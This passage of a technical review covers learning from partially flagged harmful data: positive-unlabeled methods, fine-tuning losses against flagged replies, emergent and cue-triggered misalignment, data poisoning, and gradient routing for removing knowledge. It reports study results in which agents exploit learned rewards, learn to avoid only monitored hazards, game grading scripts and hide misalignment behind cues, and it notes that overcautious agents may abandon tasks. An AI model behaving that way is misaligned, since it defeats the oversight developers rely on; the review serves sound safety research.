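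The share of successes in such a pool rises during training, but Xu and Denil assumed a fixed 50%, the value that worked best. The discriminator rated everything as failure when the value was lower and as success when it was higher. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) applied the same formula to fixed records, again using 50% throughout. A developer who repeatedly retrains an agent on its own logs would face the opposite drift, because an estimate of π from last year's log would be too high once the agent became safer.

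Xu and Denil also showed that an agent can exploit a learned reward. One agent received high rewards after dropping the object because the gripper was out of the camera's view. They added a second PU classifier to recognize states where the reward model is reliable, and set the reward to zero in all other states. A developer who learns costs would instead need a high default cost in unfamiliar states, since a cost of zero would encourage the agent to enter them.

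### Moving away from flagged behavior

Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024) object that SafeDICE may imitate undesirable behavior when the quality of the pool is unknown. Their method, *UNIQ*, tries to make the policy as different as possible from the flagged one. It learns a reward that is low on flagged steps and high elsewhere, with a penalty that discourages extreme rewards. It then clones the pool, giving more weight to actions that lead to high reward. The table shows results for pools with 400 safe and 1,600 unsafe trajectories. "Return" is the score on the task itself.

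| Task | Cost, plain cloning | Cost, SafeDICE | Cost, UNIQ | Return, SafeDICE | Return, UNIQ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Point-Goal | 48.8 | 46.8 | 27.1 | 27.0 | 23.4 |
| Car-Goal | 52.0 | 50.5 | 31.0 | 33.5 | 27.9 |
| Point-Button | 118.7 | 114.6 | 19.1 | 28.8 | 10.3 |
| Car-Button | 191.4 | 198.1 | 65.8 | 21.4 | 5.1 |

SafeDICE was barely safer than plain cloning here. UNIQ was much safer but lost most of the return on the button tasks. Hoang and colleagues explain that avoiding the unwanted actions left no high-return options. In another test, UNIQ had a lower cost than a policy cloned only from safe trajectories, so this approach can produce an agent more cautious than its safe examples. A language-model agent might be similarly cautious and refuse or abandon tasks.

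Hoang and colleagues argue that, in theory, UNIQ's result does not depend on the pool's quality. In their tests, however, UNIQ's cost on Point-Button rose from 12 to 56 as the number of safe trajectories fell from 1,600 to 100. The last step still clones actions from the pool, so the pool must contain enough good ones. Hoang and colleagues also acknowledge that flagged trajectories may contain good actions, which UNIQ does not try to extract.

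### Learning a cost for each step

*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) learns step-level costs from trajectory-level flags without estimating π. Its model predicts a cost for every step and adds up the costs over short stretches of 5 or 10 steps. Training adjusts these costs so that the average over 128 stretches from flagged trajectories is higher than the average over 128 from the pool. A single stretch of a flagged trajectory may be harmless, but the average over many should still be worse than the pool's. The method then trains the policy to imitate the pool, giving less weight to trajectories with a high predicted cost.

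The experiments used 50 flagged trajectories and 200 unlabeled ones. The table gives each method's cost minus the cost of a policy trained with true rewards and costs, so lower is better. T-REX-WBC also learns by comparing flagged trajectories with unlabeled ones, but it compares them in pairs.

| Task | Plain cloning | SafeDICE | T-REX-WBC | SafeMIL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Walker | 14.7 | 6.9 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
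| Swimmer | 89.8 | 142.6 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
| Ant | 38.5 | 41.0 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| Point-Circle | 83.4 | 65.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
| Point-Goal | 10.3 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| Point-Button | −10.7 | −11.1 | −15.1 | −10.3 |

SafeMIL was safest on four of the six tasks, but T-REX-WBC was far safer on Point-Circle. SafeDICE had a higher average cost than plain cloning on three tasks, although the confidence intervals overlapped.

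Burnwal and colleagues also tried weighting individual steps instead of whole trajectories. On the two tasks they report, the results were similar, with steps slightly better on one and trajectories on the other. This makes sense if unsafe trajectories break the rules throughout, because they contain little worth saving. In the coding example, dropping the 100 bad trajectories would discard 900 of the 9,900 ordinary steps, which is also a tolerable loss. Step-level weights should matter more when sessions are long and most contain some minor fault, since dropping every faulty session would leave little to learn from.

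Real behavior also varies by degrees from safe to unsafe. The pool in *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) contained trajectories at every level of cost. OSIL learns step costs in a similar way, then trains a second network to predict the total future cost of an action. The policy clones the pool but is penalized for high predicted costs, so it can learn to avoid an action that looks harmless but leads to harm later. On average across six tasks, OSIL did nearly 2.8 times better on cost than the best alternative, while SafeDICE performed about the same as plain cloning on most of them.

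OSIL got worse as the number of flagged trajectories fell from 50 to 5. It still outperformed the alternatives when 20% of the flagged trajectories were random draws from the pool, but more false flags made it less safe. No method learned a safe policy in a harder test, where the flagged trajectories were costly and showed poor task performance, while most of the pool showed good task performance. Burnwal and colleagues attribute this to flags that covered too little of the costly behavior.

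The most recent comparison, in *DexDICE* (2026), points to the same weakness. SafeDICE broke the cost limit on 20 of 38 tasks, which the paper attributes to flagged sets that did not cover all of the unsafe behavior. FISOR, which received the true cost of every step, stayed within the limit on 34 tasks. DexDICE learns from safe demonstrations instead of flags. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) combines expert demonstrations with undesirable ones.

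### From simulated robots to language-model agents

Two of these findings should carry over to language-model agents because they don't depend on robots. Unwanted behavior that is missing from the flagged set is likely to persist after training, and an agent trained mainly on what to avoid may stop being useful. Comparing flagged and unlabeled sessions is also a promising way to find suspicious steps that are recognizable on their own, such as a command that disables a security check.

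The reported reductions in cost are much less likely to carry over. The researchers used the true costs to select the flagged trajectories. In SafeMIL's experiments, for example, these came from the quarter of the data with the highest costs. Human reviewers would make mistakes and would be more likely to flag overt harm than subtle harm. Unsafe trajectories also made up at least a fifth of the pools in the SafeDICE and UNIQ tests that report the share, whereas a deployed agent may cause serious harm once in millions of sessions.

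Harm was also easier to detect in the simulations. A robot's speed at a given step shows whether it has exceeded a speed limit, and OSIL did almost as well with learned costs as with true ones on the three speed-limit tasks. In the break-ins that Anthropic reported, many of the commands probably resembled those of an authorized security test and were harmful because of whose system they reached. A classifier given only the commands could not learn that difference, however many examples were flagged.

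A large pretrained model might generalize better from a few flagged sessions than the small networks in these experiments, most of which had two layers of 256 units. None of the experiments tested this, although several of the papers mention toxic chatbot replies as an application. When harm is rare, a developer who only wants to clone good behavior can discard many more sessions than are actually bad and still keep most of the data. For example, if 2% of sessions are bad, the developer can discard the most suspicious 10% without knowing which step in each session was harmful.

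## Fine-tuning a language model against flagged outputs

Developers correct a language model mostly by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. In the terms used for agents, the prompt is the state and the reply is the action, and harm depends on both. Training that makes the model less likely to answer a poisoner's question with a paragraph on drug doses will usually make it less likely to give that paragraph to a nurse who asks a similar question, because similar prompts produce similar activity in the network.

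The flagged replies also come from an earlier version of the model. By the time reviewers have flagged 400 replies, the developer may have retrained the model, and the new version makes different mistakes from those in the flagged set.

False positives can also have wider effects in training than in filtering. A filter that wrongly blocks a safe reply withholds only that reply, but training that wrongly suppresses safe replies may make the model refuse a whole class of questions, such as everything about drug doses.

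### Losses for flagged replies

Let q be a prompt and y a reply. The model in training gives the reply a probability of p(y|q), and the original model gave it p₀(y|q). The change is

m(y) = log p(y|q) − log p₀(y|q).

The simplest way to use a flagged reply is to minimize its log-probability, log p(y|q). As with likelihood subtraction in a generator, this loss has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing it until the model writes nonsense. Losses proposed later shrink the gradient as the reply becomes less likely.

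Unlikelihood training dates from 2019, when researchers used it to stop models from repeating themselves. It works on tokens, the words and word fragments that a model produces one at a time. For each token in a flagged reply, the loss is

−log(1 − p),

where p is the token's probability given everything before it. Takahashi and colleagues' loss for flagged images has the same form, so here too the push nearly vanishes once the token is rare. In text, however, most tokens of a harmful reply are ordinary words, and the loss makes those less likely as well.

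Direct preference optimization (DPO), from 2023, trains on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻). Its loss is

−log σ(β·m(y⁺) − β·m(y⁻)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β is a setting. It falls as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one. A developer with only flagged replies has nothing to put in the first place. Negative preference optimization (NPO), from 2024, leaves it out:

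(2/β)·log(1 + (p/p₀)^β).

Here p and p₀ are the probabilities of the whole flagged reply. The gradient is the gradient of log p times a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks toward 0 as the reply becomes less likely than it was under the original model. With β at 0.1, the weight is still 0.67 when the reply is a thousand times less likely and 0.18 when it is ten billion times less likely. A 200-token reply becomes ten billion times less likely if each token's probability falls by only about 11%.

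NPO uses no unflagged text, so its formula assumes nothing about the pool. But when it lowers the probability of a flagged reply, other replies become more likely. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes earlier work showing that a single update of this kind moves probability toward the replies the model already favors. Suppose a model answers some prompt with overt harm 40% of the time, subtle harm 30% and a safe reply 30%, and reviewers flag only the overt harm. If training removes the overt replies and leaves the ratio of the others unchanged, total harm will fall from 70% to 50%, but subtle harm will rise from 30% to 50%.

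Wang and colleagues tested whether this effect lasts beyond a single update by measuring whether each earlier stage of training had made the fully trained models' replies more likely. Under NPO it consistently had, so training on rejected text alone moves a model steadily toward replies that nobody chose. Under DPO, the preferred replies accounted for most of the effect on familiar prompts, but the rejected replies accounted for most of it late in training on prompts from a different dataset. In reinforcement learning on the model's own fresh samples, the rejected replies did not move the model in a stable direction and mainly counteracted the preferred ones. None of these tests measured harm, but they suggest that harmful text among the "preferred" replies would matter most on prompts like those in the training set.

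### Where the losses assume clean text

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), also from 2024, does without pairs and needs only a verdict on each reply. Its loss is

- w₋·σ(β·(m(y) − z)) for an unacceptable reply, and
- w₊·σ(β·(z − m(y))) for an acceptable one.

The weights w₋ and w₊ set the importance of each kind, and z estimates how far the model has moved from the original on average. If a developer with a log of flags entered every unflagged reply as acceptable, training in the 100,000-output example would encourage 800 of the overt replies and discourage 200 just like them. This is the same mistake as the naive classifier's, but here it affects what the model writes.

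Distributional dispreference optimization (D2O) needs only bad replies from human annotators. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, proposed it after finding toxic content among the replies that annotators had marked as preferred in standard datasets. For each flagged reply y⁻, the model writes K replies of its own to the same prompt, and these serve as anchors:

−log σ((β/K)·Σ m(yᵢ) − α·m(y⁻)).

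The sum runs over the K anchors, and α sets how strongly training pushes the model away from the flagged reply. The anchors keep the model close to what it can already do, which plain suppression does not. Averaging over 11 anchors also dilutes the effect of any harmful anchor.

Dilution alone reduced harm only slightly: a separate model's harm score fell from 1.36 to 1.09. When Duan and colleagues sampled the anchors with added instructions to behave morally, the score fell to −4.27, compared with −1.02 for DPO on human-labeled pairs. The method therefore works well when the model can already write safe replies on request. If neither the model nor its instructions exclude some subtle kind of harm, the anchors will contain that harm and training will preserve it. Helpfulness dropped slightly, from −11.86 to −13.17 on a similar scale.

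Duan and colleagues considered PU learning and rejected it, partly because PU methods lack negative examples whereas alignment lacks positive ones. This objection depends on which class is called positive. If harmful replies are the positive class, D2O's data are a flagged set and an unlabeled pool, and Takahashi and colleagues later applied PU learning to generators in this way. A stronger objection is that a developer has no simple rule for recognizing good replies.

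### Adding safe replies

*Refining Positive and Toxic Samples for Dual Safety Self-Alignment of LLMs* (Xu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by generating both kinds of reply. In its method, PT-ALIGN, a model writes dangerous requests and answers each one twice, once under instructions to be harmless (the paper calls these replies "positive") and once under instructions to be toxic. Starting from fewer than 50 human annotations, one model produced 16,020 triplets, each containing a request and its two replies. Training raises the likelihood of the harmless reply and applies an unlikelihood penalty, at 0.4 of the weight, to the toxic one. The penalty starts at the first token where the two replies differ, so it doesn't apply to any opening they share.

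The table shows results for a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. The harm score comes from a separate model, and the last column is the share of correct choices on a helpfulness test.

| Training | Harm score | Helpfulness |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 2.21 | 81.4% |
| DPO on the pairs | 1.12 | 79.7% |
| KTO on the same replies | 0.44 | 78.0% |
| Harmless replies only | 0.43 | 76.3% |
| PT-ALIGN | 0.30 | 81.4% |

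Most of the improvement came from the harmless replies, which reduced the harm score by 1.78 on their own. Adding the toxic replies reduced it by another 0.13. Xu and colleagues emphasize that the toxic replies also preserved helpfulness, but the gap between 76.3% and 81.4% is only three answers on a 59-question test. A developer may gain more from writing good answers to the flagged prompts than from choosing a better loss for the flagged replies.

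Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, measured the effect of false positives. They continued pretraining a one-billion-parameter language model, adding toxic Reddit posts that a classifier had scored sentence by sentence. One version applied no loss to flagged tokens, so the model read them but did not learn to write them. The other applied an unlikelihood loss to them. Both applied the ordinary loss to all other tokens, treating them as clean.

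Both versions recognized toxic text better than a model trained normally on all the text, and wrote less of it. But unlikelihood made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit posts. Its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 17.9 instead of 17.1. Performance also fell when the researchers applied unlikelihood to sentences that were only possibly toxic, so they used it only on sentences with toxicity scores above 0.99. The version they reported therefore trained on 81 million "possibly toxic" tokens as if they were clean. A developer faces the same choice with ambiguous replies, and can mask them so that the model neither imitates them nor learns to avoid them.

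### Preference training with missing labels

A few recent preference training methods account for missing labels. These papers use good outputs as the positive examples, so the roles of good and harmful outputs must be adapted before the methods can be applied to harm.

*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write reports on X-rays. Radiologists often leave minor findings out of a report. When two specialists reread a set of images, they found that the original reports had omitted 11% of the cases of fluid around the lungs and 44% of the enlarged hearts, although the second figure is based on 32 cases. A finding is therefore labeled positive if the report mentions it and left unlabeled otherwise.

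For each image, an editing model produces two versions of a report, one that mentions the finding and one that omits it. Let z be DPO's score for the first over the second. Ordinary DPO would prefer the omission whenever the original report was silent. The corrected loss, PU-DPO, simplifies to

(average of log(1 + e^z) over all images) − π·(average of z over images with a mention),

where π is the share of images that really show the finding. This is the uPU risk with DPO's score in place of a classifier's. At its minimum, σ(z) equals the chance that the finding is present. As with uPU, a network can lower the loss without limit by memorizing the labeled images.

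When Kobayashi and colleagues deleted 10% to 30% of the mentions at random, PU-DPO still found about 76% of the true cases, while ordinary DPO found fewer as more mentions were deleted. On real reports, PU-DPO recovered more omitted findings overall than DPO, but the test had only 500 images, too few to be sure of a consistent gain. The correction did not help for enlarged hearts. A statistical test showed that the omitted cases differed from the reported ones, which violates the assumption that cases are flagged at random.

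A developer could adapt the method by pairing each logged reply with a safe alternative. If the reply was flagged, the pair would be labeled to show that the alternative is better. Otherwise, the pair would have no label. With the right π and random flagging, the trained model would favor the alternative with a probability equal to the logged reply's chance of harm. Ordinary DPO would count each unflagged reply as better than its alternative, so the probability would equal only the reply's chance of being flagged. The adapted method may also fail as the original did on enlarged hearts, because reviewers probably miss subtle harm for similar reasons.

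*Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the idea more loosely. A strong model answers each prompt once, which serves as the positive example. A small model then writes several answers, which may be good or bad. It scores each one using the strong model's answer as a reference, and is trained to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. On geometry problems, this raised one small model's win rate against GPT-4o from 61% to 72%.

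The method doesn't estimate π or correct a risk. Kou and colleagues prove that it preserves the ranking implied by the small model's scores, but they don't prove that the scores are right. The method is useful for safety because it doesn't treat the model's own replies as all acceptable, as D2O does, or as all inferior. But a model that can't recognize subtle harm would still score it highly.

### What a model can learn from text it must avoid

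To make a specific reply less likely, a network has to store something about it. Roger (2023), in *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, tested whether that information can reappear in the network's output. The experiment used Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter language model, and random passwords of 16 tokens drawn from an alphabet of 26.

1. Roger trained the model to write random passwords after the word "regular".
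2. Using DPO, Roger then trained it to avoid 2,560 particular passwords after "regular". Each appeared 60 times, always as the rejected reply.
3. Finally, Roger trained it to write 95% of the avoided passwords after the word "reverse", while continuing the earlier training.

The remaining 128 passwords appeared only as text to avoid, yet during the third stage they became 13% more likely than under random guessing, on average over eight runs. This is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0003), and new random passwords showed no such increase.

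The effect is real but tiny. A random guess matches a 16-token password about once in 4 × 10²² attempts, so nobody could have extracted one this way. The effect also appeared only under favorable conditions. The third stage directly rewarded the model for reusing other avoided passwords. Roger had to freeze half of the network during the second stage, and the effect disappeared when the held-back share reached 25%. The 13% is also a peak during training that the model did not sustain.

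The experiment therefore shows that such leakage is possible in a small model, but not that it occurs in ordinary safety training or gets worse in larger models. Roger expected freezing to matter less in much larger networks but did not show this. However, larger models memorize rare text more easily, and some training resembles the third stage. For example, a company might teach a model to avoid certain harmful replies and also to write harmful examples for testing a filter. Removing passwords, personal data and working exploits from flagged replies before training takes little effort, so it seems worth doing even if the risk is small. Confining harmful knowledge to chosen parameters is a more ambitious remedy.

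### How much missed harm changes a model

A fine-tuning set usually contains some harmful examples that nobody flagged. Training on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used training sets of 6,000 examples that mixed good and bad ones. Bad behavior on unrelated questions appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or once 75% of the code was insecure. But a feature inside the model associated with toxic characters became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the model's answers to the standard questions still showed no problem.

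Those questions can also miss bad behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a cue. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations. Models trained on up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt also asked for the answer formatted as a Python string, a model trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22% of the time. Even a model trained on 5% insecure code gave some misaligned answers with this cue. In another experiment, they fine-tuned models on poisonous recipes for fish and safe recipes for everything else. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a remark about boredom on a fishing trip and never to the same remark about a road trip.

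Adding clean data can even strengthen the unwanted behavior. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the model trained on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the instruction, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. With that much clean data, about 500 of the Michael lists, or 0.5% of the total, were enough to make the copy answer him in German.

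The same happened with misbehavior. Clarke and colleagues used examples of a model gaming its grading criteria, each under a prompt that asked it only to pass the grading script. When they trained a model on these examples alone, 6.7% of its answers to general questions under that prompt were misaligned. The rate was 15.7% when the examples made up 20% of a training set of the same size and the rest were normal answers to similar tasks under a normal prompt. Under the normal prompt, the rate stayed near 4%, about the same as before training.

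They explain this with a simple regression. In the first dataset, the task and the trigger (such as the name Michael) always occur together, so training can attribute the trait to either, and it favors the task. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger rule this out. The share of the trait that the trigger then brings out is

1 / (1 + b/nₚ + b/(a + k·n_c)),

where nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The similarity k runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for data that differ only in lacking the trigger. The constants a and b describe how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% with 100,000 matching clean ones. Unrelated clean data leaves it at 3%, and in the experiment with German, general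 instructions in place of the clean lists did indeed have no effect.

If flagging misses some harmful replies, an incomplete clean-up can produce such a mixture by accident. In the example, 800 harmful type B replies are unflagged, alongside 4,000 safe replies on the same subjects. If the harmful replies tend to follow a phrase that the safe ones lack, the safe replies provide the contrast. A developer who tested a suspicious batch by training on it alone might see nothing wrong. The evidence so far comes from small models and deliberately constructed data, and the effect requires a cue that the clean data lacks.

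No single percentage is safe for every dataset. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of the amount of clean data. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that models broadly agree on which training examples are harmful, but that the most influential examples differ between model families and sizes. The measured rates are also rough. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that they are typically based on anywhere from fewer than ten to about fifty questions, so different questions could change them.

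### What a falling flag count means

Most developers repeatedly collect flags, train the model and release the new version. If the number of flags falls each time, the model appears to be getting safer. The argument for doubting this has four premises.

1. Training removes the kinds of harm that reviewers flag most often, because those supply most of the examples.
2. Later rounds therefore produce fewer flags.
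3. The number of flags is the number of outputs times π·c, so it can fall because harm is rarer (a lower π) or because reviewers catch a smaller share of it (a lower c).
4. The harm that remains is mostly of the kinds with a low propensity, so c falls as training proceeds.

So a falling count doesn't show how much of the improvement is real. In the table's starting case, all outputs of types A and B are harmful, and reviewers catch 20% of type A and 4% of type B.

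| Situation | Harmful in A | Harmful in B | Flags | c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At the start | 1,000 | 5,000 | 400 | 6.7% |
| Training removes type A | 0 | 5,000 | 200 | 4% |
| Then type B becomes rarer | 0 | 1,250 | 50 | 4% |
| Or type B becomes harder to spot | 0 | 5,000 | 50 | 1% |

The first round halves the number of flags but reduces harm by only a sixth. The last two rows have the same number of flags, although one has four times as much harm as the other.

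The third premise is arithmetic, and the second follows from the first as long as reviewers work as before. The fourth holds if overt harm disappears first, even if training doesn't make harm subtler. Training could also shift probability from overtly harmful replies to subtly harmful ones, as in the example where subtle harm rose from 30% to 50%. How often this happens in practice is an empirical question.

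The main reply is that training on flagged harm also reduces similar harm that nobody flagged, in which case π and the flag count both fall because the model does less harm. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* provides some support. After training on insecure code had made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, training on 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training on 120 examples of correct health advice, an unrelated subject, reduced them to 0.5%. If good behavior generalizes this easily, a few hundred well-chosen examples could correct much more harmful behavior than the flags cover.

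However, Dubiński and colleagues checked for hidden misalignment in a similar experiment, training models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The models could pass the standard tests, but even after all 10,000 conversations they still gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues related to code. The training had improved answers to ordinary questions much more than answers to prompts that resembled the original bad data. A developer who relied on flags from ordinary conversations would have seen the number of flags fall to almost zero, so the misbehavior that remains can be the kind that flags don't cover. This doesn't refute the reply, since the training did remove most of the misbehavior that ordinary users would meet.

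The other option is to find new sources of flags. New reviewers, red teams and detectors have different blind spots, so one may catch harm that another misses. Internal features may help because they don't depend on how a reply looks. The toxic feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming problems, although that model scored 0% on the main misalignment test. A developer can also mix known harmful outputs into the reviewers' work each round to check whether c is falling, but this covers only the kinds of harm the developer thought to include.

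A new source of flags becomes somewhat less useful once the developer trains on it, because the model may learn to avoid only the harmful outputs that source can detect. It therefore helps to reserve at least one detector for measurement. If the flags used for training fall by 80% while the reserved detector's flags fall by 20%, much of the apparent progress is probably due to harmful outputs going undetected.

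## Removing a capability when only part of the harmful data is labeled

Fine-tuning mostly changes how a model uses knowledge it already has. A developer could instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. The usual method is to run a classifier over the collection and delete the documents it labels as dangerous. The deleted documents are the flagged set, and the rest are an unlabeled pool that includes the dangerous ones the classifier missed.

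If a filter's classifier catches 80% of the texts on making viruses more infectious, the model learns from the other 20% just as it would have without a filter. A stricter classifier misses less but deletes more harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of its target, but 56% of what it removed was harmless.

### Confining the knowledge to a removable part

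In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed training on the labeled documents instead of deleting them, while controlling where the network stores what it learns from them. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, which shows how to adjust every parameter to make the network predict that example better. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments.

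1. Add extra neurons to some of the network's layers and reserve them for the dangerous subject.
2. On labeled dangerous text, run the whole network as usual, but stop the text from changing the original neurons in those layers.
3. On all other text, update the whole network, including the reserved neurons.
4. After training, delete the reserved neurons and briefly train the rest on safe text to repair the damage.

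If every dangerous document is labeled, filtering works at least as well as gradient routing. The case for gradient routing therefore depends on unlabeled dangerous documents, which can change any part of the network. Cloud and colleagues argue that the reserved neurons tend to absorb what the network learns from these documents. Suppose the reserved neurons have already learned some virology from labeled documents. The network also uses them to process an unlabeled virology paper, so it predicts the paper fairly well and the other neurons have less to learn from it. Deleting the reserved neurons then removes knowledge that came from both labeled and unlabeled documents. If absorption were complete, labeling some of the dangerous documents would work as well as labeling all of them.

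Absorption requires the reserved neurons to be active when the network processes unlabeled text. Cloud and colleagues also tested DEMix, an older design that sends labeled dangerous text through one module and everything else through another. When some dangerous documents were unlabeled, deleting the first module did not remove the knowledge, because the second module had learned it from those documents.

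### Early evidence

The first test used a small language model and children's stories. The "dangerous" stories, a fifth of the total, mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. Whenever some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the model's ability to predict these stories than filtering did, even after the model was retrained on 64 of them. However, gradient routing also made the model worse at predicting other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

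The labels missing from that test were a random sample. In a second test, on a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues labeled only 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine". They deleted the reserved neurons, repaired the model with general text and then retrained it on two virology examples. Its loss was still 0.18 higher than before on virology text, compared with 0.03 higher on general text. Excluding the 20 labeled tokens from the calculation barely changed the virology figure, so the deletion had removed more than the labeled vocabulary.

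Cloud and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The agent had to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost on a five-by-five grid. The developer could check which one it had reached only if that square was monitored, and the agent could see which squares were monitored. An agent penalized for reaching monitored ghosts learned to avoid those and go to nearby unmonitored ones. With gradient routing, monitored episodes trained a separate module for each destination, while unmonitored episodes could change both modules. After the researchers turned off the ghost module, the agent did better than the alternatives with 1% of squares monitored, and with 5% monitored it did about as well as the alternatives did with 30%. The network and task were tiny, but the experiment showed that an agent can learn to exploit gaps in flagging and that routing can prevent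 this.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues' version, selective gradient masking, reserves neurons and attention heads (the parts that relate words to one another) in every layer. The original method blocked gradients as they passed back through the network, which distorted the updates to other parameters and still let dangerous text change some parameters that were meant to be protected from it. The new method calculates all gradients normally and then discards the unwanted ones. It also trains on some presumed-safe text with the reserved neurons and heads switched off, so the network learns to work without them.

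| Text | Reserved part | What training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled dangerous | On | Reserved part only |
| Unlabeled | On | Everything |
| Presumed safe | Off | Everything else |

The most controlled test trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. The researchers hid the labels of a chosen share of the Spanish stories. With 20% hidden, the model learned from 144 million Spanish tokens without restriction. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and 965,000 Spanish tokens. Shilov and colleagues call the ratio of 965,000 to 144 million, about 0.7%, the leakage. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

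Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the labels hidden, and it fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. These figures may be too low, because deleting part of a network can increase its errors by more than the lost knowledge explains. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this elsewhere but not when they measured leakage. Spanish and English are also unusually easy to separate because they share few words.

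Masking still looks better than filtering in the corrected results when labels are missing. With 1% of the Spanish labels hidden, masking removed Spanish almost as well as a perfect filter, while ordinary filtering did much worse. However, the masked model's English was worse, about as good as the filtered model's was 80% of the way through training. Shilov and colleagues then varied both missed and false labels. Masking removed more Spanish than filtering unless the classifier caught every Spanish story, but it left the model with worse English in most cases.

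### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The second test used a 254-million-parameter model and 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with labels from Wikipedia's topic classifier. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. The labels were incomplete even though the researchers hid none, because articles on medicine and other subjects also contain biology. They compared masking against a weak filter, which deleted only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

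The table gives the compute penalty for each subject. A penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model could reach the same performance with 38% less compute.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General subjects |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Masking removed the most biology knowledge and kept more knowledge of related subjects than the strict filter did. The negative penalties arise because the filtered models used the computation saved by skipping biology text to train on more text about other subjects. Masking made general learning about 5% less efficient, although the paper's main text gives the figure as 6%. The original form of gradient routing was far less efficient, and its final performance was roughly what the weakly filtered model reached after only a fifth of its training.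 Repeating the experiment with military articles gave much the same pattern.

Shilov and colleagues also measured how much biology text a model needed to relearn what an ordinary model knows. A model treated with RMU, a method for removing knowledge after pretraining, needed 13 million tokens. A model trained with masking needed 92 million, the same as with the strict filter, while the weak filter led to 85 million. The sevenfold advantage the paper emphasizes is over RMU. Masking's small advantage over the weak filter disappeared when the researchers compared models with equal general ability, so part of it may come from damage to the model's general ability. Masking seems to resist relearning about as well as filtering does.

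Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly by measuring how strongly unlabeled stories would change each part of the bilingual model. Spanish stories mainly changed the reserved part, as the theory predicts, but they also changed the rest of the network almost as much as English stories did. The researchers suggest that the direction of those changes matters as well as their size. This model had been trained with complete labels, so the measurement doesn't show that partial labels are enough to make the reserved part specialize.

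### Resemblance in place of a class prior

Unbiased PU learning needs π to determine how much harm to subtract from the pool. Gradient routing subtracts nothing, so it doesn't need π, and an overestimate of π can't make it suppress safe text. It also doesn't need a verified set of safe documents. In the Wikipedia test, the presumed-safe text was a random tenth of the articles the classifier had not labeled as biology, so some of it probably contained biology.

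Instead of π, the method relies on the missed documents being similar enough to the labeled ones to activate the reserved neurons, and on most safe documents not being that similar. How similar the missed documents need to be is unknown. PU estimators converge to the right answer when their assumptions hold, whereas the evidence for absorption is experimental. The developer also has to choose how much of the network to reserve and which text to route, and Cloud and colleagues found that results were sensitive to such choices. Testing on held-out flagged documents can show whether the labeled kind of knowledge is gone, but it provides little evidence about other harmful knowledge.

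### Later tests with missing labels

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a model a separate removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. In one experiment they hid half of the labels in the data for a 400-million-parameter model. After they removed the modules, the model predicted text on these subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering. On general text, the figures were 96% for removing the modules and 99% for filtering.

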